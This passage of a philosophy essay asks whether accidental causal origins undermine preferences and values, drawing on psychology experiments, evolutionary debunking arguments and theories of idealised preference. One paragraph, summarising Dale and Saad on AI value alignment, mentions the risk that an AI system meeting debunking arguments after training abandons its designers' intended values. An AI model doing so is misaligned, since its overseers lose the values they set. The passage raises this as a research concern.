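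The return of his old taste is better evidence than the timing, because so much else in Mr. B.'s life changed after the operation. Still, he is one patient, and the evidence comes from flat batteries and accidents, not from a blinded test. Mantione and colleagues reject the idea that Johnny Cash had become a new obsession, because Mr. B. enjoyed the songs, felt no anxiety before playing them and did not mind being prevented from listening. They also suggest that the treatment may have worked through his confidence. He had started calling himself "Mr. B. II", and the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. If so, the current made him more confident and he then found music that suited him, so it changed his taste only indirectly.

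On either explanation, more information would probably not have settled what Mr. B. should listen to. He preferred Johnny Cash with the stimulation on and the Rolling Stones with it off, but he knew both kinds of music well and was not missing any obvious fact about either. He even remarked that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation, and he kept listening.

Some patients who take dopamine agonists, which ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine, start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported the association in 2010, and Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026) review later research in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of impulse control disorders in 15.4% of 253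 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found a rate of 12.7% among 613 patients, compared with 1.6% among 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, found nine cases among 217 patients, or about 4%. This rate may be lower partly because a specialist confirmed the diagnoses in Shanghai, whereas one positive answer was enough in Luxembourg.

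These studies were not randomised, so patients on agonists may have differed from the others in other relevant ways. The effect of the dose makes it more likely that the drugs are responsible, but they do not affect everyone the same way. Most patients on agonists in Luxembourg showed no sign of a disorder, and the Spanish patients who had one were more likely to have had similar problems before. Many patients may also hate what they find themselves doing. On Lewis's theory, they would then be like the unwilling addict and would not value gambling at all. Mr. B. was delighted with his new taste, so his case bears more directly on value, although there is much less evidence for it.

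### Sharing money in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the game. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. A player's age, sex or wealth explained little of the variation in offers, but offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside their families.

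It seems that people would have shared differently if they had grown up elsewhere. Whether they would have valued fairness differently is less clear, because a generous offer may just be prudent among people who refuse low ones. These results also don't show that the causes of people's preferences were unrelated to whether generous sharing is worthwhile. Hunting a whale requires a crew, and the crew needs a way to divide the catch, so people in Lamalera may have become used to sharing generously because it benefits them.

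### Prices based on irrelevant numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report experiments in which preferences had a cause unrelated to worth. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her US social security number into a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay for each. A random device determined which of the two answers would count, so either could cost her real money.

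The students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much, depending on the product, as those in the lowest fifth. These were the average offers for four of the products:

| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
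| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Every row is in a sensible order. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They knew which bottle was worth more to them without knowing how much either was worth. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

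They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. For example, a woman may have a vague sense that an average bottle is worth between $5 and $30 to her. If her digits are 25, her existing preferences don't determine whether she should accept that price. Suppose she says yes. Her answer then becomes a precedent. If the average bottle is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, and her later choices will fit with the first. Someone who saw only the later choices would think she had known from the start what the bottles were worth to her.

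The next experiment tested whether the earlier result arose because the students knew too little about wine and keyboards. Before pricing anything, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. When asked for the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again, the 10-cent group named 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group named 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The gap between the groups had not closed after nine rounds, even though the participants knew what the noise was like.

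Competition did not close the gap either. Another 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid against one another to earn money by listening to the sound. Those who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for an average of 24, 38 and 67 cents to listen for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Those who had first considered a dollar asked for 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. Bids within each group converged, but groups with different starting amounts stayed apart. Something similar may happen in a culture, where people who have learned from one another can end up agreeing because they shared a starting point.

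The order of the questions also affected the prices people gave. In an experiment with 90 students, some said how much they would want to be paid to hear the noise for 100, then 300, then 600 seconds, while the others answered in the reverse order. For the same 300 seconds, the students whose sounds were getting longer asked for $5.56 and the others for $3.65. This is a small case of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of the steps.

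### Why coherence does not remove the starting point

Most idealisation procedures would remove any inconsistencies from a person's preferences. But the bids in the auction contain no inconsistency to remove. A student who asks for 24, 38 and 67 cents wants more money for longer sounds, and so does one who asks for 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. More generally, if v(x) is the value someone places on x, then for any positive number k:

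if v(x) > v(y), then k·v(x) > k·v(y).

Multiplying all her valuations by the same number preserves their order and the ratios between them. She can therefore use coherence to work out that the rare wine should cost more than the average one, but not whether to start at $9 or $28, and her social security number determined that starting point.

An idealiser can reply that we should look at more of a person's preferences. Suppose a student with high digits would pay $56 for the keyboard but only $40 for dinner at a good restaurant, even though she would rather have the dinner than the keyboard. She prefers the dinner to the keyboard, the keyboard to $50, and $50 to the dinner. These preferences form a circle, like those of the woman choosing between Paris, Rome and Athens, so coherence requires her to change at least one of them.

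The experiments suggest that people do have conflicts like this. After the 90 students had priced the noise, they ranked it among ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Their social security numbers strongly affected their prices but made no significant difference to their rankings. In another experiment, the starting numbers did not significantly affect whether students preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice. If people's comparisons between experiences are steadier than their prices, making all their preferences coherent could correct the prices. However, Ariely and colleagues also found that starting numbers affected a comparison that involved no money. They asked 59 people in Berkeley to choose between the noise and a drink of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid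 the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

Making a person's preferences coherent can probably correct an accident that affects only a few of them, but an upbringing affects far more. Suppose a woman grew up among musicians and got from them her love of music, her friends, her heroes and her sense of what wastes time. If she checked her love of music against the rest of her outlook, she would mostly be checking it against things that came from the same childhood.

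### Attempts to repeat the pricing experiments

Anchoring is the effect of an initial number on a later judgement. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of research on many kinds of judgement, found a large effect overall. A preprint of the same work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, estimates it at 0.82 standard deviations, based on 2,603 results. But the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or people had a financial incentive. The original pricing experiments were striking because they found anchoring under those conditions.

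In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no anchoring of prices. In a later experiment in Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then named the lowest price they would take. The 20% of people with the highest rolls asked for about 7% more than the 20% with the lowest, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed an effect like the one Ariely and colleagues reported. Nineteen studies with real stakes, taken together, also showed no effect of openly random numbers on people's valuations, though numbers that might have seemed informative did affect them.

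A social security number may influence people because they think it is informative. In an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson that used such numbers, about a third of the participants said they had thought the number was informative. A student who is asked whether she would pay $80 for a keyboard may suspect that the figure is a hint about its value. If that is why the number affects her, she is making a factual mistake, like the man who takes petrol for gin, and full information would correct it.

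One of the original experiments counts against this explanation. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students consider 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, in either rising or falling order. If the students had treated these numbers as information, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three. But for the last sound, those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45. The sample was small, however, and has to be weighed against the later failures. On balance, it now seems doubtful that a plainly random number can determine the price people put on something familiar.

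Even so, correcting the student's mistake would not tell her what the keyboard is worth to her. She might be left with only a range. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three further studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. In such cases, full information can remove a bad reason for an answer without supplying a better one. The point about coherence holds whatever the replications show, because it applies to any starting point, however the person came by it.

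### Reversed answers to moral questions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test how well people know their own moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked each to rate twelve statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to read out three of the statements and explain their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had come away from the questionnaire and exposed the opposite versions of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

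People noticed only 47% of the reversed answers, even when Hall and colleagues counted those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a more extreme rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they generally had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else.

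Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy to object by setting no time limit, promising not to judge anyone's opinions, and giving people several chances to report suspicions. But participants could accept an answer in their own handwriting without changing their minds, and some may simply have trusted what was on the page. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in similar experiments have come to like a swapped option more within seconds. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues later found that reversing people's political answers could shift their attitudes for at least a week, and that the shift was larger when people had also argued for the false answer.

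These results should make us cautious about the reasons people give for their preferences. If people can sincerely defend answers they never gave, then someone's good arguments for a preference may not be what led her to it. The musician can speak eloquently about why music matters, but if she had become a farmer, as she nearly did, she would have spoken just as eloquently about the land. Long reflection may sometimes correct a preference, but at other times it may only help a person better defend whatever view she believes she holds.

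### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call a preference arbitrary may mean that it could have been otherwise, that its cause had nothing to do with the worth of its object, that the same process could have produced a preference for anything, or that someone else imposed it. The cases above differ in which of these are true. Love of one's home town is a useful comparison because almost everyone knows they could have grown up somewhere else.

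| Preference | Could have been otherwise | Cause ignored worth | Any content would have done | Someone else imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| A Parkinson's patient's urge to gamble | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Generous sharing in Lamalera | Yes | Doubtful | Within limits | Partly, through upbringing |
| A price based on social security digits | Yes | Yes | Within a range | Partly |
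| A reversed moral answer | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Love of one's home town | Yes | Partly | Almost any town | Rarely |

Dopamine agonists show that a cause can produce preferences regardless of whether their objects are worth wanting, yet be unable to produce just any preference. The compulsions doctors associate with these drugs tend to be of a few kinds, such as gambling, shopping, eating and sex. Attachment to a home town is much more flexible, since a child can become attached to almost any place. But it still depends partly on worth, because she also loves the river she swam in and the neighbours who were kind to her. Evolution, similarly, may have favoured an attitude because it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not its object was worth caring about.

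Only some of these preferences were imposed by other people. The experimenters chose the reversed answers and deceived people about them. Nobody chose Johnny Cash for Mr. B., who had consented to the operation for another reason. Parents choose where their child grows up, but usually for a job or a house. A preference is more troubling when someone has deliberately restricted a person's options until she stops wanting what she cannot have, but the objection is then partly to how others treated her, as well as to the accident of her history.

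Full information would remove some of these preferences and leave others. A student who learned that her price came from her social security number would probably drop that price, but she would still value the rare wine above the average one. A person who learned of the paper trick would lose her main reason for accepting the reversed answer, unless her new arguments had convinced her. The gambler could know exactly what the drug was doing and what he was losing, and still feel the urge. People in Lamalera could sensibly keep their own custom after learning how the Machiguenga share. Mr. B. kept his taste even though he suspected where it came from.

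Learning why one loves one's home town hardly affects that love. A woman can know that she would have loved Leeds if she had grown up there and still love Bristol, because her love doesn't depend on thinking Bristol is the better city. Full information therefore tends to remove preferences that depend on a mistake, but many accidental preferences do not. It is harder to say whether she should be equally relaxed about the origins of her moral values, since most people think cruelty is worse than kindness, not merely less familiar.

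### From prices and opinions to deep values

Pricing a keyboard is very different from devoting one's life to something. The students had no stake in the price, and most of them had probably never thought about it before. A devotion that has lasted for thirty years may be more stable because it has withstood a great deal of experience, or only because the person has arranged her life around it. Half-hour experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The survey on morality comes closer to testing what people live for, but rating a statement is still very different from living by it.

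Ordinary observation gives better evidence than laboratory studies that deep values could have been different. Children who grow up in devout Catholic families seldom become devout Hindus, and vice versa. Many of them would have had another faith if they had grown up in another family. But this does not tell us whether either family's teaching was based on anything worth believing in or living for.

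On an idealised-preference account, preferences constitute value, so the causes of our most basic preferences could not have responded to any independent worth. The critic therefore does not need experiments to establish this part of the Origin premise against an idealiser. She needs evidence only that those causes could easily have produced other preferences. That evidence is good for musical tastes and ways of sharing, but the experiments give no such support for a change in the basic dislike of unpleasant experiences. The students at MIT, for example, wanted more money to listen to a longer scream, whatever number they started with.

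## Whether a value's causal origin counts against it

A musician might learn that she would have loved farming if the adoption agency had placed her elsewhere. This helps explain why she loves music, but it isn't obviously a reason against loving it. According to the No-privilege premise, a love with such a history has no better claim than the love of farming she nearly had. A common reply is that we should judge a value on its merits, however anyone came to hold it.

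### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat an explanation of how someone came to hold a view as proof that the view is mistaken. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing, when he seemed to see a snake seize its own tail. A daydream is not evidence about molecules, but chemists have confirmed by other means that benzene is a ring. Derek Parfit made a similar point about ethics in 1984. According to Mogensen's *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of a moral belief has "neutral implications", because by itself it cannot show whether the belief is justified.

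Some causal explanations count in a belief's favour. Roger White (2010) gives an example in *You just believe that because*. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. So someone who says "you just believe that because your parents did" must mean that the cause is not also a reason.

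Learning what caused a belief can also remove your reason for holding it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) adapts an example of Richard Joyce's in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia, but you should stop relying on it because the pill would have convinced you either way. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it removes the grounds for a belief without giving evidence that the belief is false, and a debunking argument is meant to undercut a value in the same way.

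The charge of a genetic fallacy is therefore fair against anyone who infers "this is wrong" directly from "your upbringing caused this", but it is not a good answer to someone who claims only that you have lost your justification. The charge also assumes that we can examine a view's merits separately from its cause. After finding out about the pill, you could ask a botanist about baobabs, but it is harder to say whom the musician could ask about music.

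### Cohen's choice of university and Darwin's bees

When the philosopher G. A. Cohen left Canada in the 1950s, he could have gone to graduate school at Oxford or Harvard, and he chose Oxford because Europe seemed more romantic. Like his fellow students there, he came to believe that some truths are analytic, meaning true purely because of what the words mean, while others are synthetic and depend on how the world is. His contemporaries at Harvard came to reject this distinction. Cohen thought he could say that he believed in it because he had studied at Oxford, and this disturbed him, since studying there is no evidence for it. He felt the same about his egalitarian politics, which he attributed to growing up among working-class Marxists in Montreal.

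Cohen also imagined identical twins, separated at birth, who become a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet as adults and argue about religion, neither hears anything new or changes her mind. Each then realises that she would almost certainly have the other's faith if she had grown up in the other's home. Cohen thought this should make it harder for both of them to keep their convictions. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious, and points out that if it were sound, people would have to abandon as irrational many religious and other beliefs from their upbringing.

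Charles Darwin had already raised the issue for whole species. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough, though not necessarily one like ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Reviewers were appalled, and one of them, Frances Cobbe, complained that Darwin had reduced the moral sense to a "provincial prejudice" of this little world.

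Mogensen compares human morality to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tails, unlike the vertical tails of fish, because they descend from land mammals whose spines bent up and down as they ran, and natural selection adapted that movement for swimming. The difference isn't due to whales living in parts of the sea where a horizontal tail works better. Similarly, some of our moral intuitions may be what they are because we descend from apes rather than insects.

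### Whether an origin matters apart from disagreement

Mogensen shows that, contrary to what these cases suggest, you need not always lose confidence in a belief when you would have believed the opposite but for some irrelevant factor. Such factors can put people in a good position to find things out. Albert, for example, believes that his corner shop closes at midnight. One night he eats too much spaghetti, cannot sleep, goes for a walk and finds the shop open at one in the morning. His love of spaghetti is irrelevant to the shop's opening hours, and without it he would still be wrong about them, but he should be perfectly confident about what he saw. Similarly, a man who studied probability to impress a woman can trust his improved judgement, even though he would have given different answers if he had never met her.

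Mogensen reports that White also rejects the suggestion that Cohen is in trouble because he could be right only by luck. White supposes that the United States had blacklisted Cohen for his communist sympathies, so that he could never have gone to Harvard. Cohen would then have been at no real risk of learning philosophy there, but his position seems no more comfortable.

White suspects the worry comes from ordinary disagreement. Suppose Oxford and Harvard are the only places to study philosophy, and everyone at Oxford accepts the distinction while everyone at Harvard rejects it. Then suppose instead that the same number of philosophers accept and reject it, but they are scattered at random between the two universities. White sees no clear reason for a believer at Oxford to be less worried in the second case. If he is right, "you just believe that because you went to Oxford" is mainly a vivid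 way of reminding someone that many good philosophers disagree with her.

Mogensen agrees that it is disagreement that undermines our confidence in a belief, but he thinks the causes of the disagreement affect how much. If a father thinks his daughter is a talented violinist and you think she is mediocre, you can discount his opinion because he is biased. If you then learn that his bias didn't affect this judgment, his opinion becomes harder to discount. Likewise, when we have no idea why people disagree with us, we can suspect that they were careless or knew too little. Once we learn that they disagree merely because they went to a different university, we can no longer dismiss their view on those grounds. This seems a good answer to White, since learning the origin of a disagreement can affect how confident we should be even if the origin by itself would give us no reason for doubt.

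A further problem is that the bees do not exist. Cohen thought that an imaginary twin with different politics should trouble him as much as a real one. White replied that someone could always disagree with us, whether we are right or wrong, so the mere possibility is no evidence of error. Mogensen answers with a case adapted from David Christensen. Eighteen people are splitting a restaurant bill, and you calculate that each owes $43. Your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, make it $45, so you should doubt your answer. If you had instead foreseen their answer and used a mind-changing ray-gun to make them all agree with you before they worked it out, you should be just as doubtful, because they would have disagreed without your interference, which is irrelevant to the sum. Mogensen thinks that the absence of moral bees is likewise irrelevant to ethics, so we should treat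 their dissent as if they existed.

This leaves only a conflict between our intuitions and the bees', which Mogensen argues gives us a reason to doubt ours. He thinks we may trust our intuitions by default, but that being ours does not make them more trustworthy than anyone else's. This is less convincing than the restaurant case, because we have good evidence that the other diners can do arithmetic but none that an intelligent bee would be good at ethics. Someone who thinks we are entitled to start from our own intuitions, because we have nothing else to start from, can reasonably reject his argument at this step.

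Even if the argument works, it does not affect every moral belief equally. Mogensen suggests that our views about family obligations, property and equality may well reflect our particular ancestry. But perhaps a code without any concern for others would not count as a morality. In that case any moral species would share some benevolence with us, and its ancestry would not explain that benevolence.

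### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In 2006 Sharon Street gave a debunking argument that does not rely on disagreement. She directs it against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Street begins with the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. For example, nearly everyone thinks people have reason to look after their own children, and ancestors who were indifferent to their children would have left fewer descendants. She then asks the realist how selection pressures were related to the independent truths about value.

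Suppose the realist says that the selection pressures that shaped our values were unrelated to the truth about value. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near that truth. A realist who accepts this should doubt most of what she values.

Suppose instead the realist says that they were related, because ancestors who recognised the truth about value were more likely to survive and have children. This scientific hypothesis has a simpler competitor. Parents who felt strongly that they should feed their children would have had more surviving children whether or not the feeling was correct. Street thinks the simpler hypothesis is better because it explains the same facts without mentioning independent values. The realist must therefore choose between scepticism and a worse scientific explanation.

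Mogensen doubts that the coincidence between our evolved values and the moral truth is a problem. He argues that we can't call it improbable without saying how likely each possible moral truth was beforehand, and that there is no good way to do this. Treating them all as equally likely leads to familiar paradoxes, especially if there are infinitely many. He compares Street's argument with the claim that the laws of physics suit life too well for this to be an accident, which faces the same difficulty.

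This is a fair criticism of any attempt to calculate the odds, but realists still face the difficulty. If someone chose a belief and used a mind-altering pill to induce it, nobody could calculate the odds that the belief is true, but we still should not rely on it once we know where it came from. Realists seem to need some account of how beings like us could have come to recognise value, even if they cannot say how surprising it would be if we had done so by chance.

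### Why preference-based accounts escape the dilemma

Street herself concluded that we should reject realism, and that once we do so, evolution need not disturb our values. The reason is easiest to see with some artificial numbers. Suppose evolution could have given us any of 100 sets of values, each equally likely, and only one set matches the independent truth. If nothing connects the causes of our values with that truth, then

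P(our values match the truth) = 1/100.

On an idealised-preference account, the standard for a set of values V is I(V), what creatures with those values would want after idealisation, and there is no independent truth for V to match. If evolution had given us a different V, the standard would have been different too. Our present values may still fall short of I(V), since we make mistakes that idealisation would correct, but our idealised values meet the standard with probability 1, whichever V we got. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody doubts the rules of etiquette on learning that history might have produced different ones, because people's attitudes settle what the rules are.

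A debunking argument about reliability therefore threatens realists, who think that our preferences should track value, but not idealisers, who think that our preferences constitute it. Evolution may still pose a problem for Michael Smith, an idealiser who holds that people have reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things. An intelligent, fully rational bee that still wanted to kill her brothers would show that such agents don't all agree, and the more easily evolution could have produced such a creature, the less likely agreement is. Lewis is less vulnerable to this example because he appeals only to what "we" would value, and he can exclude the bees from "we".

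Accounts that make value relative to each person are the safest from Mogensen's argument from disagreement. He claims that the argument works whether or not moral facts depend on our attitudes, since we should take other people's opinions about the yen-pound exchange rate as seriously as their opinions about an ancient mass extinction, although only the exchange rate is a matter of convention. That seems right, but both questions have the same answer for everyone. If the musician says that music is valuable relative to her, and the farmer she might have been says that farming is valuable relative to *her*, they are not disagreeing. Mogensen allows that his argument may fail on Max Kölbel's version of relativism, where two people can contradict each other without either being mistaken, and the musician and the farmer do not even contradict each other.

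Evolution can still matter indirectly. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if she reflected on it with full information, because of certain facts about evolution. On an idealised-preference account, evidence for those facts is evidence that her belief is mistaken. But the belief's origin counts against it only because she would treat that origin as a reason to give the belief up, so someone who would be unmoved by the same facts could keep the same belief.

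Dale and Saad's main concern is which values people should give to advanced AI systems. A popular proposal is to use the preferences people would have if they were rational and fully informed. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments could still matter on this proposal, even though it may seem to make them irrelevant, because rational and fully informed people might well want an AI system to take the evolutionary origins of their values into account. There is also a practical risk that a system that first encounters debunking arguments after training will abandon the values its designers intended it to have.

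### Arbitrariness without error

If an intelligent bee were fully informed and perfectly coherent and still thought it her duty to kill her brothers, an account that makes value relative to each agent would imply that she and we are each right about what is valuable relative to ourselves. Most people would still be disturbed to learn that their horror of killing a brother has no more in its favour than her enthusiasm. Since on this account there is no truth they could have missed, their worry would be that their horror has no real authority, even over themselves.

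Parfit's regress argument would apply to our horror even if evolution could only have produced creatures who shared it, so the problem does not depend on our happening to have evolved from apes.

Now suppose that our horror at killing a brother is still an accident, but that killing a brother is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. We were then very lucky to descend from creatures who came to see this, much as the man in Mogensen's example was lucky to fall in love with someone who cared about probability. Knowing this might make us humble, and we would have to answer Street's argument, but we would not think our horror arbitrary.

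So the lack of authority comes from the lack of independent support, not from the accident. The history still helps the critic by showing that the rival preferences are not just a philosopher's invention, since the musician really might have been a farmer. But it illustrates her argument more than it serves as an essential premise.

This also affects the charge of a genetic fallacy. A realist can consistently make that charge, because she thinks that music and farming have merits which do not depend on how anyone came to care about them. An idealiser who tells the critic to judge the musician's love of music on its merits must name a merit other than coherence and surviving full information, since the farmer's love of the land has those too. Idealised-preference accounts avoid Street's dilemma by giving up independent worth, but that worth is what makes it a fallacy to judge a value by its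 origin. The No-privilege premise therefore looks strong against them, though it leaves open that each preference has a good claim on the woman who has it.

### Losing a desire on learning its source

If a value's origin does not matter when there is no truth to get wrong, it is puzzling that people sometimes drop a desire when they learn where it came from. Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause. If she knew that her feelings came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers, she would reject them. She would seem to have discovered that something was wrong with those feelings.

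Betty may have been treating her zeal as evidence. Suppose she wants to relieve suffering and assumed that a cause she felt so strongly about must relieve a great deal of it. Learning that she was only trying to impress Beatrice undercuts this assumption, just as learning about the pill undercuts your belief about baobabs. An idealiser can easily accept this, since Betty was mistaken about how to achieve something she already values.

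But suppose she knows exactly what the cause achieves and values it for its own sake. Then she has no such belief to correct. A further preference not to adopt ideals out of vanity might explain why she turns against her zeal. But that preference has a causal origin too. Perhaps her parents despised vanity, and in another family she would have thought it charming to take up a friend's causes. As with the imagined urge to count blades of grass, full information does not give the wish to be rid of a desire more authority than the desire itself.

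Alternatively, Betty's zeal may simply fade. Hearing that his ex-wife's new husband loves a song may cause a man to stop liking it, even though he hasn't discovered anything wrong with the song. If Betty is like him, she has lost a desire without learning that it was unjustified.

We can tell these possibilities apart by imagining another woman, Clara, whose zeal for the cause has the same source as Betty's. Clara learns the truth, laughs at herself and goes on caring as much as before. If Betty has learned that her desire was unjustified, Clara's is unjustified too and she ought to give it up, but if Betty's desire merely went away, Clara is doing nothing wrong.

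On a full-information account, the cause is valuable relative to Clara but not relative to Betty, because only Clara's desire survives learning the facts. This is so even though their desires began in exactly the same way. It may be the right result, since plenty of people take up climbing or politics to impress someone and are still devoted to it long after they have forgotten whom. But it means that Betty's discovery shows only that she is the sort of person who would drop her zeal, not that the zeal was defective. An idealiser who thinks that Clara is also making a mistake has to say that some origins disqualify a preference, whatever the person herself thinks of them.

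### Personal loves and moral convictions

Most of us are like Clara about the people we love. Hardly anyone thinks less of her marriage on realising that she would never have met her husband if she had caught an earlier train. Harry Frankfurt explained this by saying that his children were so valuable to him because he loved them, rather than that he loved them because he recognised how valuable they were. If love works this way, an accident could not have led him to love them by mistake, because his love did not rest on a judgement about their value.

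Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, explains the same attitude without giving up realism. She compares valuing something to having expertise. In her example, a janitor entering a professor's study notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices a rare orchid from Borneo, and a detective notices that someone has cleaned the room suspiciously well. They notice different things, but all of them are there. Similarly, a person who heard a lot of classical music as a child may be good at hearing what is valuable in it, while someone else is better at appreciating the blues. Each has her ability by accident, but it is still an ability. Kirwin thinks being a parent likewise gives people a special view of how wonderful their children are, so parents who each find their own children fascinating can all be right.

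She supports this with her experience of changing her mind. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, she did not feel that she had merely switched from being bored by big red squares to enjoying them. The paintings seemed to her to have always had a depth that she had failed to see. Kirwin also describes a change for the worse, which suggests that people are not simply flattering their latest tastes. In her twenties she enjoyed obscure European films, but now she mostly watches reruns of crime dramas, and she regards this as the loss of an ability. She does not claim that only a realist can explain such experiences, and she is right not to. Mr. B. was deeply moved by Johnny Cash until the batteries in his stimulator ran down. His feelings would have been the same whether the electric current let him hear something valuable in the songs or just made him like them.

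Frankfurt and Kirwin disagree about where value comes from, but on both views one person's love does not make another's a mistake. Kirwin thinks that peanut-butter-cup and vanilla ice cream really are both good, and that someone who dislikes all ice cream is missing something, as a colour-blind person is, but is not wrong. The woman who loves Bristol can therefore be glad that other people love Leeds.

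Moral convictions are harder to reconcile. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one's brother cannot regard the bee's sense of duty as a different but equally good thing to care about. Kirwin accepts that people can be mistaken and blameworthy about some values, and she suggests that this may be what makes those values moral. Her comparison with expertise is then much less reassuring, because if one creature has learned from its history that killing its brothers is wrong, another cannot have learned from its own that the same killing is a duty.

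Moral convictions also affect people who do not share them. Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash required nothing of his neighbours, but people use their moral convictions to blame, stop and sometimes imprison others. Someone who stops a killer usually thinks she has a better justification than the accident of her evolutionary ancestry.

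## Screening out preferences with bad histories

An idealiser can agree that every preference has an accidental history and still think that only some histories matter. Growing up among musicians seems a good way to come to love music, while putting up with inescapable beatings seems a bad way to form a preference about marriage. An account of value could therefore exclude preferences with bad histories and idealise the rest. This screen would not help us choose between the musician and the farmer, since both had decent childhoods. But it would contradict the No-privilege premise in the cases that trouble people most, because a preference formed in freedom would have a better claim than one formed under oppression.

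### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox as its model of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to restricted options. Elster directed the example against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from grapes he thinks are sour. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so it is odd to justify keeping him from them by pointing to what he wants.

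As Donald Bruckner has noted, the fable of the fox and the grapes has two readings. The fox may have a false belief about how the grapes taste, or his tastes may have changed, so that grapes of the same sweetness are now too sour for him. Full information would correct the false belief but would not reverse the change of taste. An idealiser therefore needs to screen the fox's preference for a bad history only if his tastes have changed.

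Some people adapt their desires on purpose. A Stoic or a Buddhist may train herself to want only what she can have, because she wants her desires to fit the world. Elster calls this character planning and sees nothing irrational in it. The fox has no such plan, and a causal process he does not notice brings his desires into line with what is available.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that he thinks changes due to learning are likely to be permanent, whereas someone with adaptive preferences will like the city while she lives there and the country when she moves back. This is only a rough test, since people can lose a taste they acquired by learning, as Kirwin lost hers for obscure European films.

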